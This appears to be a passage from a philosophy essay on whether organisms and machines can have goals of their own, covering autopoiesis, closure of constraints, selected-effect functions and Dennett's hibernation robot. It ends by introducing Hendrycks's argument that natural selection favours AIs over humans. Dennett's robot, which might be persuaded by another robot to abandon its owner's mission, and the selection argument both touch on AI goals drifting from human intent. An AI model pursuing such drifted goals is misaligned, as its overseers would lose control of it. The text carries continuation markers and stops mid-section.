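The embryo also shows that a warm body falls apart because its chemistry keeps breaking it down after repair has stopped, not quite because it is isolated. Extreme cold stops both the breakdown and the repair. A parked robot also decays, but more slowly. Its seals crack, its contacts corrode, and a battery left flat for too long may never take a charge again. "Any length of time" was therefore an exaggeration. If organisms and robots differed only in that organisms decay in minutes or days and robots in years, the difference would not be very deep.

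Activity also affects decay differently in robots and organisms. Running a robot generally wears it out faster, because its bearings grind down and its battery loses a little capacity with each charge. An organism wears too, but its activity also supplies the materials and energy it uses to repair and rebuild itself. Andryushchenko's claim about isolation is too strong, but her example of the idle computers illustrates this difference well, because a computer generally lasts longer when idle, whereas a warm-blooded animal dies if all its activity stops.

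Computer memory is a problem for the converse. In most computers, the main memory holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to read and rewrite every bit many times a second. If the power fails, the contents usually fade within seconds and nothing in the chip can bring them back. The contents therefore disintegrate irreversibly in isolation, but it would be strange to say that a stored letter needs electricity for its own sake. One might reply that the chip survives, but so does a dead mouse's skeleton, so it matters which structure we count. A better reply is that the letter does nothing to keep itself in memory, since the circuit would preserve a string of zeros just as well.

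Storms are harder to dismiss. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, a founder of modern probability theory, left among his papers a plan for a work on cybernetics, which an editor printed in a commentary on Kolmogorov's letter to the cyberneticist Axel Berg (1961), *Письмо А. И. Бергу*. The plan begins with types of stability, such as that of a crystal lattice, and gives storms and tornadoes as examples of stability "with renewal of matter and energy". A hurricane's winds increase evaporation from the warm sea, and the vapour releases heat as it condenses, which drives the winds. Over land, a hurricane usually weakens within a day or two. So it falls apart in isolation and its own activity helps to keep it going, yet few people would say that it needs the sea in the way that a fish does.

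The hurricane does not regulate its supply of heat, since it does not turn back towards warm water when the heat runs low. Teplov's tortoise turns towards its energy supply, but that supply only keeps it moving and does not hold its parts together. The bacterium swimming towards sugar regulates its supply and also needs it to keep its body in repair.

So disintegrating in isolation is neither necessary nor sufficient for having needs of one's own. Andryushchenko's argument still supports a narrower point about active systems, which is that Teplov's tortoise regulates its charge but doesn't maintain itself by doing so. Later theorists of "precariousness", the condition of a system that falls apart unless it keeps acting to maintain itself, start from much the same contrast between regulation and self-maintenance.

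This point doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Andryushchenko expected "great victories" from people who tried to build mental life by organic synthesis and chemical transformation, so she didn't think an artificial origin was the obstacle. Her only arguments against inorganic machines were that adding valves would not take anyone beyond physics, and that science had no facts in favour of creating thought that way. But if what matters is that a system's activity repairs its own decay, a metal machine that did this would qualify.

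### Can there be a goal that nobody set?

Andryushchenko's argument about the toy relied on someone having chosen the toy's reaction. Kolmogorov questioned whether a goal needs anyone to choose it. He lectured on "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University in April 1961, and a colleague wrote up a popular version, which Kolmogorov endorsed in all essentials. Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis (1968) printed this version in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, directly after their preface, which takes nearly the opposite view.

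Cyberneticists commonly said they studied systems with aims set in advance, which Kolmogorov thought too narrow for anyone who wanted to know how such systems originate. He thought cybernetics also had to explain how ordinary cause and effect in complex systems leads, by natural development, to a system that we can regard as acting purposefully. (The translation says "rationally", but the Russian was probably *tselesoobrazno*, "in a way that suits an end".) He expected borderline cases, such as a seed crystal, which he called an intermediate form because it grows in a suitable medium but one can't pick out separate organs in it.

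He then turned to heredity. We say that its mechanism has the purpose of recreating a given form while leaving room for variation and progress, but "who establishes this purpose?" He also asked who, except the system itself, gives the system the purpose of developing by weeding out unsuitable copies and multiplying the improved ones.

Kolmogorov evidently expected the answer "nobody else". But it doesn't follow that the system set the purpose, since perhaps nothing did. Moreover, the "system" that weeds out copies is a whole line of organisms over many generations. A single bacterium inherits the result, and whether this makes its goals its own is a question about natural selection. Kolmogorov's argument is still a good answer to the idea that every goal begins with somebody's decision. He also said that anyone who imitates life with automata has to take into account that aims change during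 evolution. If engineers built machines that copied themselves with variations, later generations might pursue goals that no engineer had given them.

Kolmogorov and Andryushchenko disagreed most sharply about what a study of purposeful systems could leave out. Kolmogorov wanted to study the origin of such systems in general, without the details of their energy supply or chemistry, and to ask only how the ability to store and accumulate information developed. That may be enough to explain where goals come from. But the examples of isolation suggest that Andryushchenko was right to want more, because a description in terms of information doesn't show whether a system's activity is repairing it or wearing it out.

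Kolmogorov told Berg he feared that his theses would cause much argument. One was that if we define "living" and "thinking" purely by what a system can do, we must accept that people could in principle create living and thinking beings artificially. Berg, an admiral and engineer who headed the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, wrote in 1962 that machines do not think and never will. P. V. Kopnin (1964), in *Теорія пізнання та кібернетика* ("Theory of Knowledge and Cybernetics"), quoted Kolmogorov's thesis and called such views wrong, but for a quite different reason from Andryushchenko's. He thought that the subject who thinks and acts is a human being, and that what makes us human is our social nature, which biology alone cannot supply.

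The 1968 preface made a similar argument about purposes. Berg and his co-editors wrote that cybernetic devices take over human labour "only because man has created them" to a particular design and for a particular purpose. They said this would hold even in the "almost fantastic case" of machines that reproduced themselves or built improved versions. If science one day grew artificial organisms with some kind of mental life, the editors saw hardly any basis for calling these "machines", because that would confuse two different concepts.

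This position is hard to refute, partly because the editors would not count the most likely counterexample as a machine. Kolmogorov had objected to this kind of move in the lecture they were introducing. He said that some people get around these questions by defining a machine as an artificial creation of man, and that it was "hardly intelligent" to avoid interesting questions by restricting terminology.

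In *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról*, a Hungarian article on why people denied that machines could think, Gáspár (1976) made fun of the related argument that a machine is only ever a tool. Someone had written that asking whether the microscope or the person sees better is senseless, because we can only say that a person sees better with a microscope than without one. Gáspár replied that, by the same reasoning, an aeroplane doesn't fly, and we can only say that people fly better with one than without one. He thought such writers looked only at a machine's relation to its users and ignored its relation to its surroundings.

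His criticism also applies to the preface. Berg and his co-editors were right that human purposes would explain why the first self-reproducing machines existed. But if the builders died and the machines went on collecting metal and making copies that nobody wanted, this activity would no longer benefit any person, even though it began with the builders' purpose.

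## How can staying alive give an organism goals?

If machines kept copying themselves after their builders died, they would serve no person, which raises the question of whether they would serve themselves. Since the 1970s, a group of biologists and philosophers has argued that a system can serve itself if its activity keeps producing the parts that carry out that activity. They think this circular process gives an organism goals, and standards of success and failure, without a designer. Many of them cite Kant's concept of natural purposes as a forerunner, according to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a study of their approach.

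### A network that makes its own parts

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such a system *autopoietic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components. Through their interactions, these components keep the network going and separate the system from its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell. A car factory is *allopoietic*, because it makes something other than itself, and the cars it makes don't repair the factory.

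Maturana and Varela called organisms machines and didn't think that autopoiesis gave an organism goals. They allowed talk of goals and functions only as an aid to research, as the philosophers of biology Mossio and Bich explain in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2014). Maturana and Varela objected to crediting one part, the genetic program, with the work of the whole organism, and they thought that evolutionary history explained nothing about how an individual organism works now. Mossio and Bich share both complaints but think that giving up goals hides what is different about organisms. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis does involve an intrinsic teleology.

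The definition also leaves it unclear where a system ends. If we count the suppliers, workers, dealers and customers as parts of the car factory, the whole system begins to look autopoietic, because the cars bring in the money that maintains the presses.

### Closure of constraints in a cell

Clouds produce rain, rain fills rivers, rivers run into the sea, and water evaporating from the sea forms new clouds. Each stage helps cause the next and so, indirectly, itself. The philosopher Georg Toepfer has accepted that such cycles are teleological. Mossio and Bich think they aren't, because the water cycle does not make the things that steer it.

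Their argument relies on a distinction between processes and constraints. A process transforms something, as when an engine turns fuel into heat and exhaust. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it. The cylinder and piston of an engine confine hot gas so that it pushes in one direction, whereas in the open air the same gas would only warm its surroundings. An engine does not build its own cylinders, but the biologist Stuart Kauffman suggested that living things use some of their work to make the constraints that allow them to do work.

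Maël Montévil and Mossio defined constraints and closure exactly in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015). During a given period, a structure is a constraint on a process if it affects the process and the process does not change the structure's relevant features. One constraint depends on another if the process that makes or repairs the first needs the second. A set of constraints is *closed* if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it.

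A much simplified bacterium meets the definition:

| Constraint | What it does | What the cell needs to make or repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane and its transport proteins | Lets sugar in and stops the cell's contents from drifting away | Lipid-building enzymes; ribosomes |
| Sugar-splitting enzymes | Speed up the reactions that release energy from sugar | Ribosomes |
| Lipid-building enzymes | Join small molecules into the fatty material of the membrane | Ribosomes |
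| Ribosomes | Join amino acids into proteins, including all the enzymes | Energy from the sugar-splitting enzymes; a membrane to hold the ingredients together |

Metabolism is the flow of reactions that these constraints channel. Sugar is not in the first column because the cell uses it up. A cell can therefore be closed with respect to its constraints and still be open to matter and energy, as it must be to live.

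The water cycle is not closed in this sense, because it does not make the slopes that channel its rivers. Rivers do cut their own beds, but Mossio and Bich reply that the water would still circulate if they didn't. A computer's memory is not closed either, because the circuit that maintains the stored charges by rewriting them does not depend on those charges.

### From the circle to functions and goals

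A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) wanted to explain two features of functions. A heart's function seems to explain why hearts exist, and it sets a standard that a particular heart may fail to meet.

Mossio and colleagues found faults in the existing theories. Some philosophers define a part's function as its contribution to some larger capacity of the system. By that definition, the small-scale movements of air that contribute to a hurricane's large-scale pattern would have functions, and nobody thinks they do. Others took their notion of a goal from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, and so had trouble distinguishing an organism from a physical system that merely settles into equilibrium. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z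 if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Most of his successors have taken the "because" to refer to past natural selection, but Mossio and colleagues look for the explanation in the present organism.

On their account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation of the system and that organisation in turn produces or maintains the part. The system must also be differentiated, meaning it has several such parts making different contributions. The heart qualifies because its pumping sends oxygen round the body, including to the heart's own muscle, which soon begins to die if the blood stops. Its pumping therefore partly explains why it still exists, while the thumping sound it makes does not. Sugar helps to maintain a bacterium, but the bacterium doesn't make sugar from its surroundings, so the sugar is useful to it without having a function.

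Mossio and Bich apply the same reasoning to the whole organism. An organism exists partly because of the effects of its own activity, and they identify its goal with the conditions of its existence. They sum this up as "biological systems are what they do". A knife is different because its purpose, cutting, doesn't keep it in existence.

This theory explains something Kant did not, which is how the way a body is organised gives a particular movement its goal. The bacterium makes the filaments it swims with, swimming brings it to sugar, and sugar provides the energy and material for more filaments. Swimming is therefore part of the cycle that keeps the cell alive, and on this theory the goal of swimming is to keep the cell alive. As with feedback, this explanation doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

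### The candle flame and the bacterium

In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard argues that function emerges in certain systems that are far from equilibrium, meaning that they last only as long as energy or matter flows through them. A candle flame is such a system. Its heat keeps it hot enough to burn, vaporises wax into fuel, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. Bickhard concludes that a flame tends to maintain itself. But the essay *Living systems* points out that nobody says a flame consumes wax because it wants to go on existing.

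Mossio and Bich report that experts disagree about whether flames, hurricanes and other patterns that form spontaneously in a flow of energy maintain themselves. Some think the pattern acts as a constraint that helps to keep itself going. Others think outside conditions determine everything and observers merely read self-maintenance into it. Mossio and Bich accept that if the first group is right, a flame has a minimal intrinsic purpose, although its parts have no functions because they have no division of labour. Their position is consistent, but most people would take a flame with a purpose of its own as a sign that the theory's requirements for purpose are too weak.

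Bickhard sets a stricter requirement than self-maintenance, which he calls *recursive* self-maintenance: the system must be able to switch between activities according to which of them will maintain it in the present conditions. A candle flame has only one way of keeping itself going, so when the wax runs low it can't do anything different and goes out. When a bacterium detects the sugar concentration falling, it tumbles and sets off in another direction.

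A system that can switch its behaviour can also switch wrongly, whereas a flame can go out but cannot make a mistake. *Escherichia coli*, for example, will swim towards D-fucose, a sugar it cannot use as food. The bacterium in effect presupposes, falsely, that swimming in this direction will help keep it alive. It fails by a standard that comes from its own self-maintenance, while a torpedo that chases a decoy fails by the navy's standard.

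### Adaptivity and agency

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, came to a similar conclusion by looking at what autopoiesis leaves out. A cell is either autopoietic or it isn't. A well-fed cell and a cell that will starve within the hour both qualify, so autopoiesis distinguishes life from death but not better from worse. It doesn't account for illness or fatigue, or explain why the starving cell should do anything before it is too late.

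Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. We can picture the states in which an organism can survive as a region with a boundary. An adaptive organism can, at least in some circumstances, distinguish changes that carry it towards the boundary from changes that carry it away, and it acts to slow or reverse the dangerous ones before it reaches the boundary. Ashby's homeostat, by comparison, changed its wiring only after a magnet had left its range.

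It is unclear how much of a bacterium's swimming is adaptive in this sense. The response to fucose suggests that the cell's receptors detect chemicals that usually go with food, whatever the cell's own state. But *E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's energy production, so some of its swimming depends on how well it is doing. Biologists have to establish adaptivity for each behaviour and can't infer it from the organism being alive.

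Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, now also thinks that closure of constraints is too narrow a basis for purpose, because it concentrates on how organisms produce their parts. He would start instead from organisms' ability to control their internal workings and behaviour to maintain themselves. For example, the enzymes *E. coli* uses to digest milk sugar are constraints like any other, but the cell also controls when it makes them. It does so only when milk sugar is present and better food is scarce.

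Adaptivity is one ingredient of agency, the ability to act as opposed to merely undergoing things. Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for it in *Defining Agency* (2009):

- *Individuality*: the system itself, and not just an observer, distinguishes it from its surroundings. A cell does this by building its membrane.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of what it does. A bacterium that swims meets this condition and one that drifts in a current does not.
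- *Normativity*: the system regulates its activity by norms of its own, so that the activity can succeed or fail. A muscle spasm comes from within the body but isn't regulated towards anything.

A thermostat arguably meets the second condition when it switches on the heating, but it doesn't meet the other two. These later ideas go well beyond Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call developments in this area extensions of the theory, or "perhaps even departures" from it.

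### Autonomy, precariousness and goal-directedness

Writers in this tradition often use "autonomy", "goal-directedness" and "agency" for overlapping things. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to distinguish them. An *autonomous* system regenerates the constraints it depends on while matter and energy pass through it. They deny that flames and vortices do this. A system is *goal-directed*, in their biological sense, if its organisation biases it towards conditions in which it can continue. It is an *agent* if it also adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of future events, by means that it produces and maintains itself. They add a condition, open-endedness, for systems that can change what matters to them, for instance by acquiring a new kind of sensor.

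Precariousness means that each constraint works only for a limited time, so the system has to rebuild it before it fails. We can imagine a system that can rebuild all its parts but whose parts never wear out. It would not need to maintain itself, and nothing it did would affect whether it lasted. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that norms appear once autonomy is precarious, because some courses of action then preserve the system and others lead to its breakdown. In practice every cell is both autonomous and precarious, and they sometimes include precarious conditions in their account of autonomy, so this part of their scheme separates two ideas more than two kinds of system. Goal-directedness in the ordinary engineering sense is easier to find on its own, since a thermostat has a goal without regenerating anything.

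The title of *A Matter of Time* refers to timing, which a table of constraints leaves out. An enzyme may act in a thousandth of a second and last for hours, and the cell takes some time to make another. The circle holds only if the replacements arrive soon enough. A cell whose enzymes broke down faster than its ribosomes could replace them would still fit the table for a while before it died.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest testing for closure by disabling one constraint and seeing whether the system's own processes restore it or compensate for its loss. This is more informative than Andryushchenko's isolation test, because if an experimenter damages one part but leaves the energy supply intact, an animal may repair the part and an ordinary robot won't.

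For the parts that connect a signal to its consequences, such as a receptor, they propose a Semantic Closure Index:

SCI = Σ(W × P × F) / ΣW

Here W is how much a part matters to the system's survival. P is 1 if processes inside the system produce or maintain the part, and F is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Otherwise each is 0. A robot with two equally important working sensors, only one of which it could rebuild, would score 0.5. Someone still has to decide what counts as survival before assigning the weights, and for a thermostat that is in dispute. López-Díaz and Gershenson call the formula a first approximation, and so far they offer expected results for various systems, not measured scores.

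López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that a synthetic, nonliving system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints and met the other conditions. Reproduction alone would not be enough. In 2025 Katla and colleagues described polymer bubbles that grow and multiply, but López-Díaz and Gershenson expect the bubbles to score low unless they turn out to build the parts that link signals to responses.

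### Reproduction, self-sacrifice and human projects

If an organism's goal is its own continued existence, some animals use the last of their strength to act against that goal when they reproduce. A Pacific salmon stops feeding, swims upriver, spawns and soon dies. In many octopus species, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied in 2011 that an organisation can outlast the individual. This has a physical basis, since a salmon's egg is a cell from her own body, and the membrane, enzymes and ribosomes her body made function in the embryo from the start. The circle of constraints continues from parent to offspring, so reproduction can be one of the functions that maintain it. However, the individual salmon still gains nothing, so the reply changes who benefits. Mossio and Bich criticise evolutionary accounts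 for finding purpose in the lineage and neglecting the individual organism, but this reply from their own side moves some way towards the lineage.

A worker honeybee usually dies when she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting stays in the skin. She normally has no offspring to carry on her organisation, so anyone who bases goals on self-maintenance has to explain her sting by the larger system it helps maintain. Mossio and Bich allow for closure at several levels at once, in cells, in the bodies that cells form, and possibly in symbioses and ecosystems. A bee colony is a plausible candidate. The cells that destroy themselves between an embryo's fingers are a clearer case, because the body they belong to needs them to die in order to develop properly. But if ecosystems are closed too, then a forest has goals, and Mossio and Bich say they don't object to that in principle.

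Some bacteria are harder to explain in this way. When certain viruses infect them, they activate a mechanism that kills the cell before the virus can multiply, which protects nearby bacteria. These neighbours are separate organisms that can live apart, so they don't obviously form a larger self-maintaining system. One solution, following a 2006 proposal by Craig DeLancey, counts a trait as having a function if it helps maintain its own system *or* other systems of the same kind. This correctly gives the mechanism a function, but self-maintenance no longer explains why helping other systems should count. The appeal of including them seems to come from natural selection, which can favour self-destruction if the neighbours carry the same genes.

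Many human projects have nothing to do with survival, which raises a different problem. Spending thirty years writing a history of Byzantine coins doesn't help a person stay alive. A hunger striker knowingly acts against her own survival, and so do some people who kill themselves. Many suicides occur during a mental illness, and one might describe the illness as a failure of self-regulation. But it would be a mistake to call a hunger striker ill just because the theory can't otherwise explain her goal.

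Defenders can reply that the need to stay alive limits an organism's goals but doesn't determine them. Barrett describes the original framework of autopoiesis as "purely proscriptive", meaning that its norms rule out only what would destroy the organism. This reply allows for the historian of coins, but defenders must then concede that her goal doesn't come from her metabolism, which only keeps her alive to pursue it. The reply doesn't explain the hunger striker, who breaks the norm against self-destruction.

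Varela's successors in the "enactive" school of cognitive science, including Di Paolo and Thompson, offer a more ambitious reply, which is that habits maintain themselves as bodies do. Each time a pianist practises, she strengthens the skills and inclinations that bring her back to the piano, and without practice they fade. Perhaps a person's commitments and her sense of who she is hold together in a similar way, and the hunger striker is preserving them while her body starves. This fits the way people talk about betraying a cause. But it is much harder to list the constraints that make up an identity than those that make up a bacterium. Bad habits also maintain themselves, and a smoker may dearly want to be rid of hers, so its persistence is hardly her goal.

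The theory therefore explains how an organism can have any goals at all more convincingly than it explains which goals a person has. *What is Agency?* (Virenque and Mossio, 2023) itself lists the transition from agency to cognition among the challenges the theory faces.

### From "tends to persist" to "ought to persist"

The fact that something tends to persist doesn't mean it ought to, even if it is a bacterium. Tumour cells, for example, maintain themselves very well, but nobody thinks they should.

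Mossio and Bich argue that the norm is conditional: "the system must behave in a specific way, otherwise it would cease to exist". A bacterium ought to find sugar in the same sense that a plant ought to have water. The norm is relative to the system, so a tumour cell can do well by its own standard while killing the patient, and the norm doesn't imply anything about what anyone morally ought to do.

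A critic may object that a snowman must also meet a condition to keep existing, since it has to stay below freezing, yet it has no norms. Defenders can reply that a snowman does nothing to keep itself cold, whereas the activity we judge by the norm in a bacterium also produces the bacterium. Nobody can choose what will keep a given cell alive the way an engineer can choose a thermostat's setting. This answers the charge that the norm is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that survival matters to the bacterium in any richer sense. Barrett argues that the nature of value has stayed ambiguous in enactive theory since Weber and Varela's paper, even after others added adaptivity and agency.

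Parts that fail raise a more technical difficulty. If a heart has its function because it now helps to maintain the body, a heart that stops pumping seems to lose that function, but we want to say that it still has the function and is failing to perform it. Adaptivity partly answers this. When a heart weakens, nerves speed it up, blood vessels tighten, and the kidneys hold back salt and water. These responses tend to restore the circulation, so the body contains a standard that the heart is falling short of. But some failures provoke no such response. If a kitten is born blind, its body may do nothing that tends to restore its sight. We apparently have to compare its eyes with those of other cats to say that they ought to see, and the kitten's self-maintenance doesn't supply that comparison.

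## Did natural selection give organisms their goals from outside?

A kitten born blind has eyes because its ancestors could see. Cats with working eyes caught more prey and left more kittens, which inherited the genes that build eyes. This history, unlike the kitten's own body, provides a standard for its eyes. They ought to see, because sight is the reason eyes were passed down. But the history also strengthens the sceptic's case that the bacterium's goal came from outside, as the thermostat's did, since the bacterium didn't choose its goal either.

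### Why the heart is for pumping and not for thumping

The *selected-effect function* of a part is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of its kind. Animals whose hearts pumped well tended to leave more offspring, who inherited similar hearts. Thumping spread as well, but only because heart valves make a noise when they close. So this theory also counts pumping, but not thumping, as a function of the heart.

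The heart's thumping can still save someone's life if a doctor hears a murmur and a surgeon replaces the faulty valve. On the selected-effect theory, the noise still has no function, because it did nothing to spread the genes for hearts. On the organisational account, a part's function depends on how it now helps to maintain the system that maintains it, so the noise would seem to have a function in that patient.

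The theory also solves a puzzle about causes. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. But deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and the philosopher Garson asks how an effect could explain its own cause. According to the theory, the effect occurred in earlier zebras. Their stripes kept flies off, and today's zebras have stripes because those earlier ones bred.

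Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Without a history of selection, this definition was too loose. *Functional explanation*, a University of Hong Kong course page, gives a well-known counterexample. A pebble in a stream props up a rock, and without the rock the current would wash the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, but nobody thinks this is its function. The selected-effect theory excludes the pebble because it isn't a copy of earlier pebbles that propped up rocks.

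Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gave a rough version of a definition she had worked out five years before. A thing has the "proper function" of doing F if it meets one of two conditions:

- *Copying*: it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- *Production*: something that itself has the function of getting F done made it, as its normal way of getting F done.

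A heart meets the copying condition, while a newly invented can opener meets the production condition, because someone's intention to open cans led to it and Millikan thinks that intentions have functions too. She calls the can opener's function "derived". A diseased heart that can't pump and a can opener that won't open anything both keep their functions, because those functions depend on their history, which damage doesn't change.

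One objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart does in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so the meaning of "function" can't involve selection. Millikan replied that she was explaining what functions turn out to be, much as chemists found out that water is H₂O, and not what people have in mind when they use the word. Neander defended the same theory in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), but thought the defence shouldn't depend on giving up conceptual analysis. García-Valdecasas and Deacon criticise the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but say that, among accounts that base function on a trait's history, it is the most widely accepted in biology.

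Millikan applies her definition to instinctive behaviour as well as to organs. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors fed themselves that way, and that history makes finding food the purpose of its swimming. The goal therefore comes from the past, and the swimming has that goal whether or not it does this particular bacterium any good.

### A lucky mutation and an instant double

Suppose a mutation lets an enzyme in one bacterium split a sugar that none of the cell's ancestors could use. Other food has run out, and the new sugar keeps the cell alive. On the organisational account, splitting the sugar is immediately a function of the enzyme, because it supplies energy that the cell uses to make more of the enzyme. On the selected-effect theory, it is only a lucky accident in the first cell and becomes a function in the cell's descendants, which have the enzyme because it kept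 their ancestor alive.

That verdict on the first cell is less harsh than it sounds, because we distinguish luck from function in other cases too. If a Bible in a soldier's breast pocket stops a bullet, it doesn't follow that the Bible was for stopping bullets.

Millikan herself discussed a more extreme case, in which scattered molecules come together by cosmic accident to form an exact double of you. The double has no ancestors and nobody made it. She accepted that its heart would not have the function of pumping blood, and that when it scratched an itch, the scratching would have no function either. She compared the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She argued that nothing remotely so complex has come about in our world without the right history, so we can safely treat complex organisation as a sign of purpose, though it is only a sign, as red litmus paper is a sign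 of acid.

On the organisational account, the double's heart has a function as soon as its pumping helps to keep the body alive. Millikan would also change her verdict fairly soon, since she counts learned behaviour as having functions. Once the double went back to a kitchen because it had found food there before, going to the kitchen would have a function.

Her reply that such doubles never occur doesn't help much with machines, because engineers make things that have no ancestors. Suppose chemists assembled an exact copy of a natural bacterium, molecule by molecule, to clean up spilt syrup. Under the production condition, the copy's swimming would have the function the chemists gave it, while the natural bacterium's swimming would have the function of feeding the cell. Yet the two would swim alike, and both would starve without sugar. The selected-effect theory explains how the natural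 bacterium came to swim towards sugar, but it leaves out the need for sugar that both cells share.

### Dennett's robot

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used natural selection to argue against the idea that human thoughts have a kind of meaning no artefact could have. A written sentence is about whales only because people write and read it that way, so philosophers call its meaning *derived*. A person's thought about a whale doesn't seem to need a reader, and John Searle, another American philosopher, held that such thoughts have *original* meaning, or "intrinsic intentionality" (intentionality is the property of being about something).

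In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett started with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size, weight and metal. If the local drinks company chose the machine for that purpose, then taking a balboa is now correct and taking an American quarter is an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. His opponents could easily accept this, because they thought that a vending machine's states don't really mean anything. So he described a much more capable machine:

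1. You want to see the 25th century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401.
2. The capsule will need energy and protection for about 400 years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. If you put it in a fixed installation, as a plant stays in one spot, someone may decide to build a motorway there. You therefore build a giant robot, which can move about like an animal, and put the capsule inside.
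3. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans.
4. Other people may have the same idea. Your robot may have to compete with theirs for energy, water and lubricants, and judge when an alliance would pay.
5. You gave the robot one ultimate goal, which is to preserve you, but it works out lesser goals for itself. Some of these may take a century, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon your mission.

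Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived meaning has to say that this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything. Dennett replied that we are in the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't look for food or run from a leopard, so selection has favoured genes that build bodies to do these things, with brains that work out lesser goals as they go along.

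So either the robot can come to have goals of its own, even though its owner built it to serve him, or our goals are no more our own than the robot's are. Dennett thought that our thoughts have derived meaning, just as the robot's do, and that a shopping list in the head has no more original meaning than one on paper. But he also thought that people can learn to ignore the "goal" of preserving their genes and decide for themselves what is worth living for. He evidently thought that someone with a derived purpose can still acquire others.

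Philosophers mostly dismissed or ignored this idea. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled being dumbfounded by their response, since the biology behind the idea was not controversial.

Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett was criticising, took the other side of the dilemma. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original meaning by learning from its surroundings, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. Dennett answered that natural selection also works by trial and error. If a few years of learning can give a robot's states a meaning of their own, millions of years of selection should be able to do the same for an animal's instincts. Jerry Fodor, another opponent of Dennett's, questioned whether there is a definite point at which Dretske's learner stops practising and its mistakes begin to count.

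### Is natural selection a designer?

The robot serves its builder's aim, and a thermostat serves the aim of the people who set it, but natural selection has no aim for a bacterium to serve, and neither does anyone else. Dennett agreed that selection has no foresight, though he still wrote about "what Mother Nature had in mind", because biologists need some way of saying what a trait is for. One of his examples was the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It does this because the other chicks would compete for food, but the cuckoo surely has no idea of that reason, and nobody else had it in mind when the behavior evolved.

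It is also misleading to say that selection acts from outside, because it isn't a force separate from the bacteria's eating, dividing and dying. The bacteria that swam towards sugar fed themselves and multiplied, so the history behind the swimming is largely a history of cells maintaining themselves. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extended the organisational account from parents to offspring, and critics replied that this made it a version of the historical theory. The two theories are probably closer than the case of the instant double suggests.

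An engineer can build a torpedo, which destroys itself solely for someone else's benefit. Natural selection can't produce an organism that does this for another species. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that if any part of one species had formed exclusively for the good of another, it would "annihilate" his theory. Natural selection therefore limits who can benefit from an organism's goals, while a designer can build a machine to benefit anyone.

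Genes benefit only in a thin sense, though a follower of Dawkins might answer that they, and not organisms, are the beneficiaries. A gene either gets copied or doesn't, but it has no life that could go well or badly, unlike Dennett's sleeper, who can wake up in 2401 and be glad or sorry that he did. Some genes do spread at the expense of the animals that carry them. Male house mice with one copy of a piece of chromosome called the *t* haplotype can pass it to 90% or more of their young, instead of the usual half, although mice with two copies often die before birth or grow up to be sterile males. We can say that the *t* haplotype is bad for mice only because mice have a good that differs from the spread of their genes.

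The robot might have a good of its own too. Dennett describes it looking for energy and lubricants, but he doesn't say whether it rebuilds its worn-out parts. Over four centuries it would presumably have to, and if it did, it would maintain itself much as an organism does, even while carrying out its owner's wishes.

Searle's view doesn't depend on where brains came from. In 1980 he allowed that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but denied that running a program would be enough. A written sentence has derived meaning because its meaning depends on how people use it, not because people made it. Parents make a child, but the child's thoughts don't therefore mean whatever the parents intended. If this is what "derived" means, we can't conclude that our thoughts have derived meaning just because selection produced our minds. Dennett would ask what fixes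 the meaning of a thought if neither its history nor anybody's use of it does. Searle's appeal to the causal powers of brains doesn't really answer that question. His defense also covers only creatures that have thoughts, so he can't say why the bacterium's goal is its own.

The argument from beneficiaries covers the bacterium, since finding sugar is good for it wherever the goal came from. Defenders of the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goals can therefore keep it, but they can't base it only on where a goal came from. They also have to accept that any robot that benefits in the same way has goals of its own.

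### Selection among AI systems

If selection can produce goals that nobody intended, it might do so in software. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The systems vary, because companies adapt them to different jobs. New versions resemble old ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate them. Some versions spread more than others.

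Hendrycks relies on an equation that George Price published in 1970, which applies to anything that leaves successors, biological or not:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

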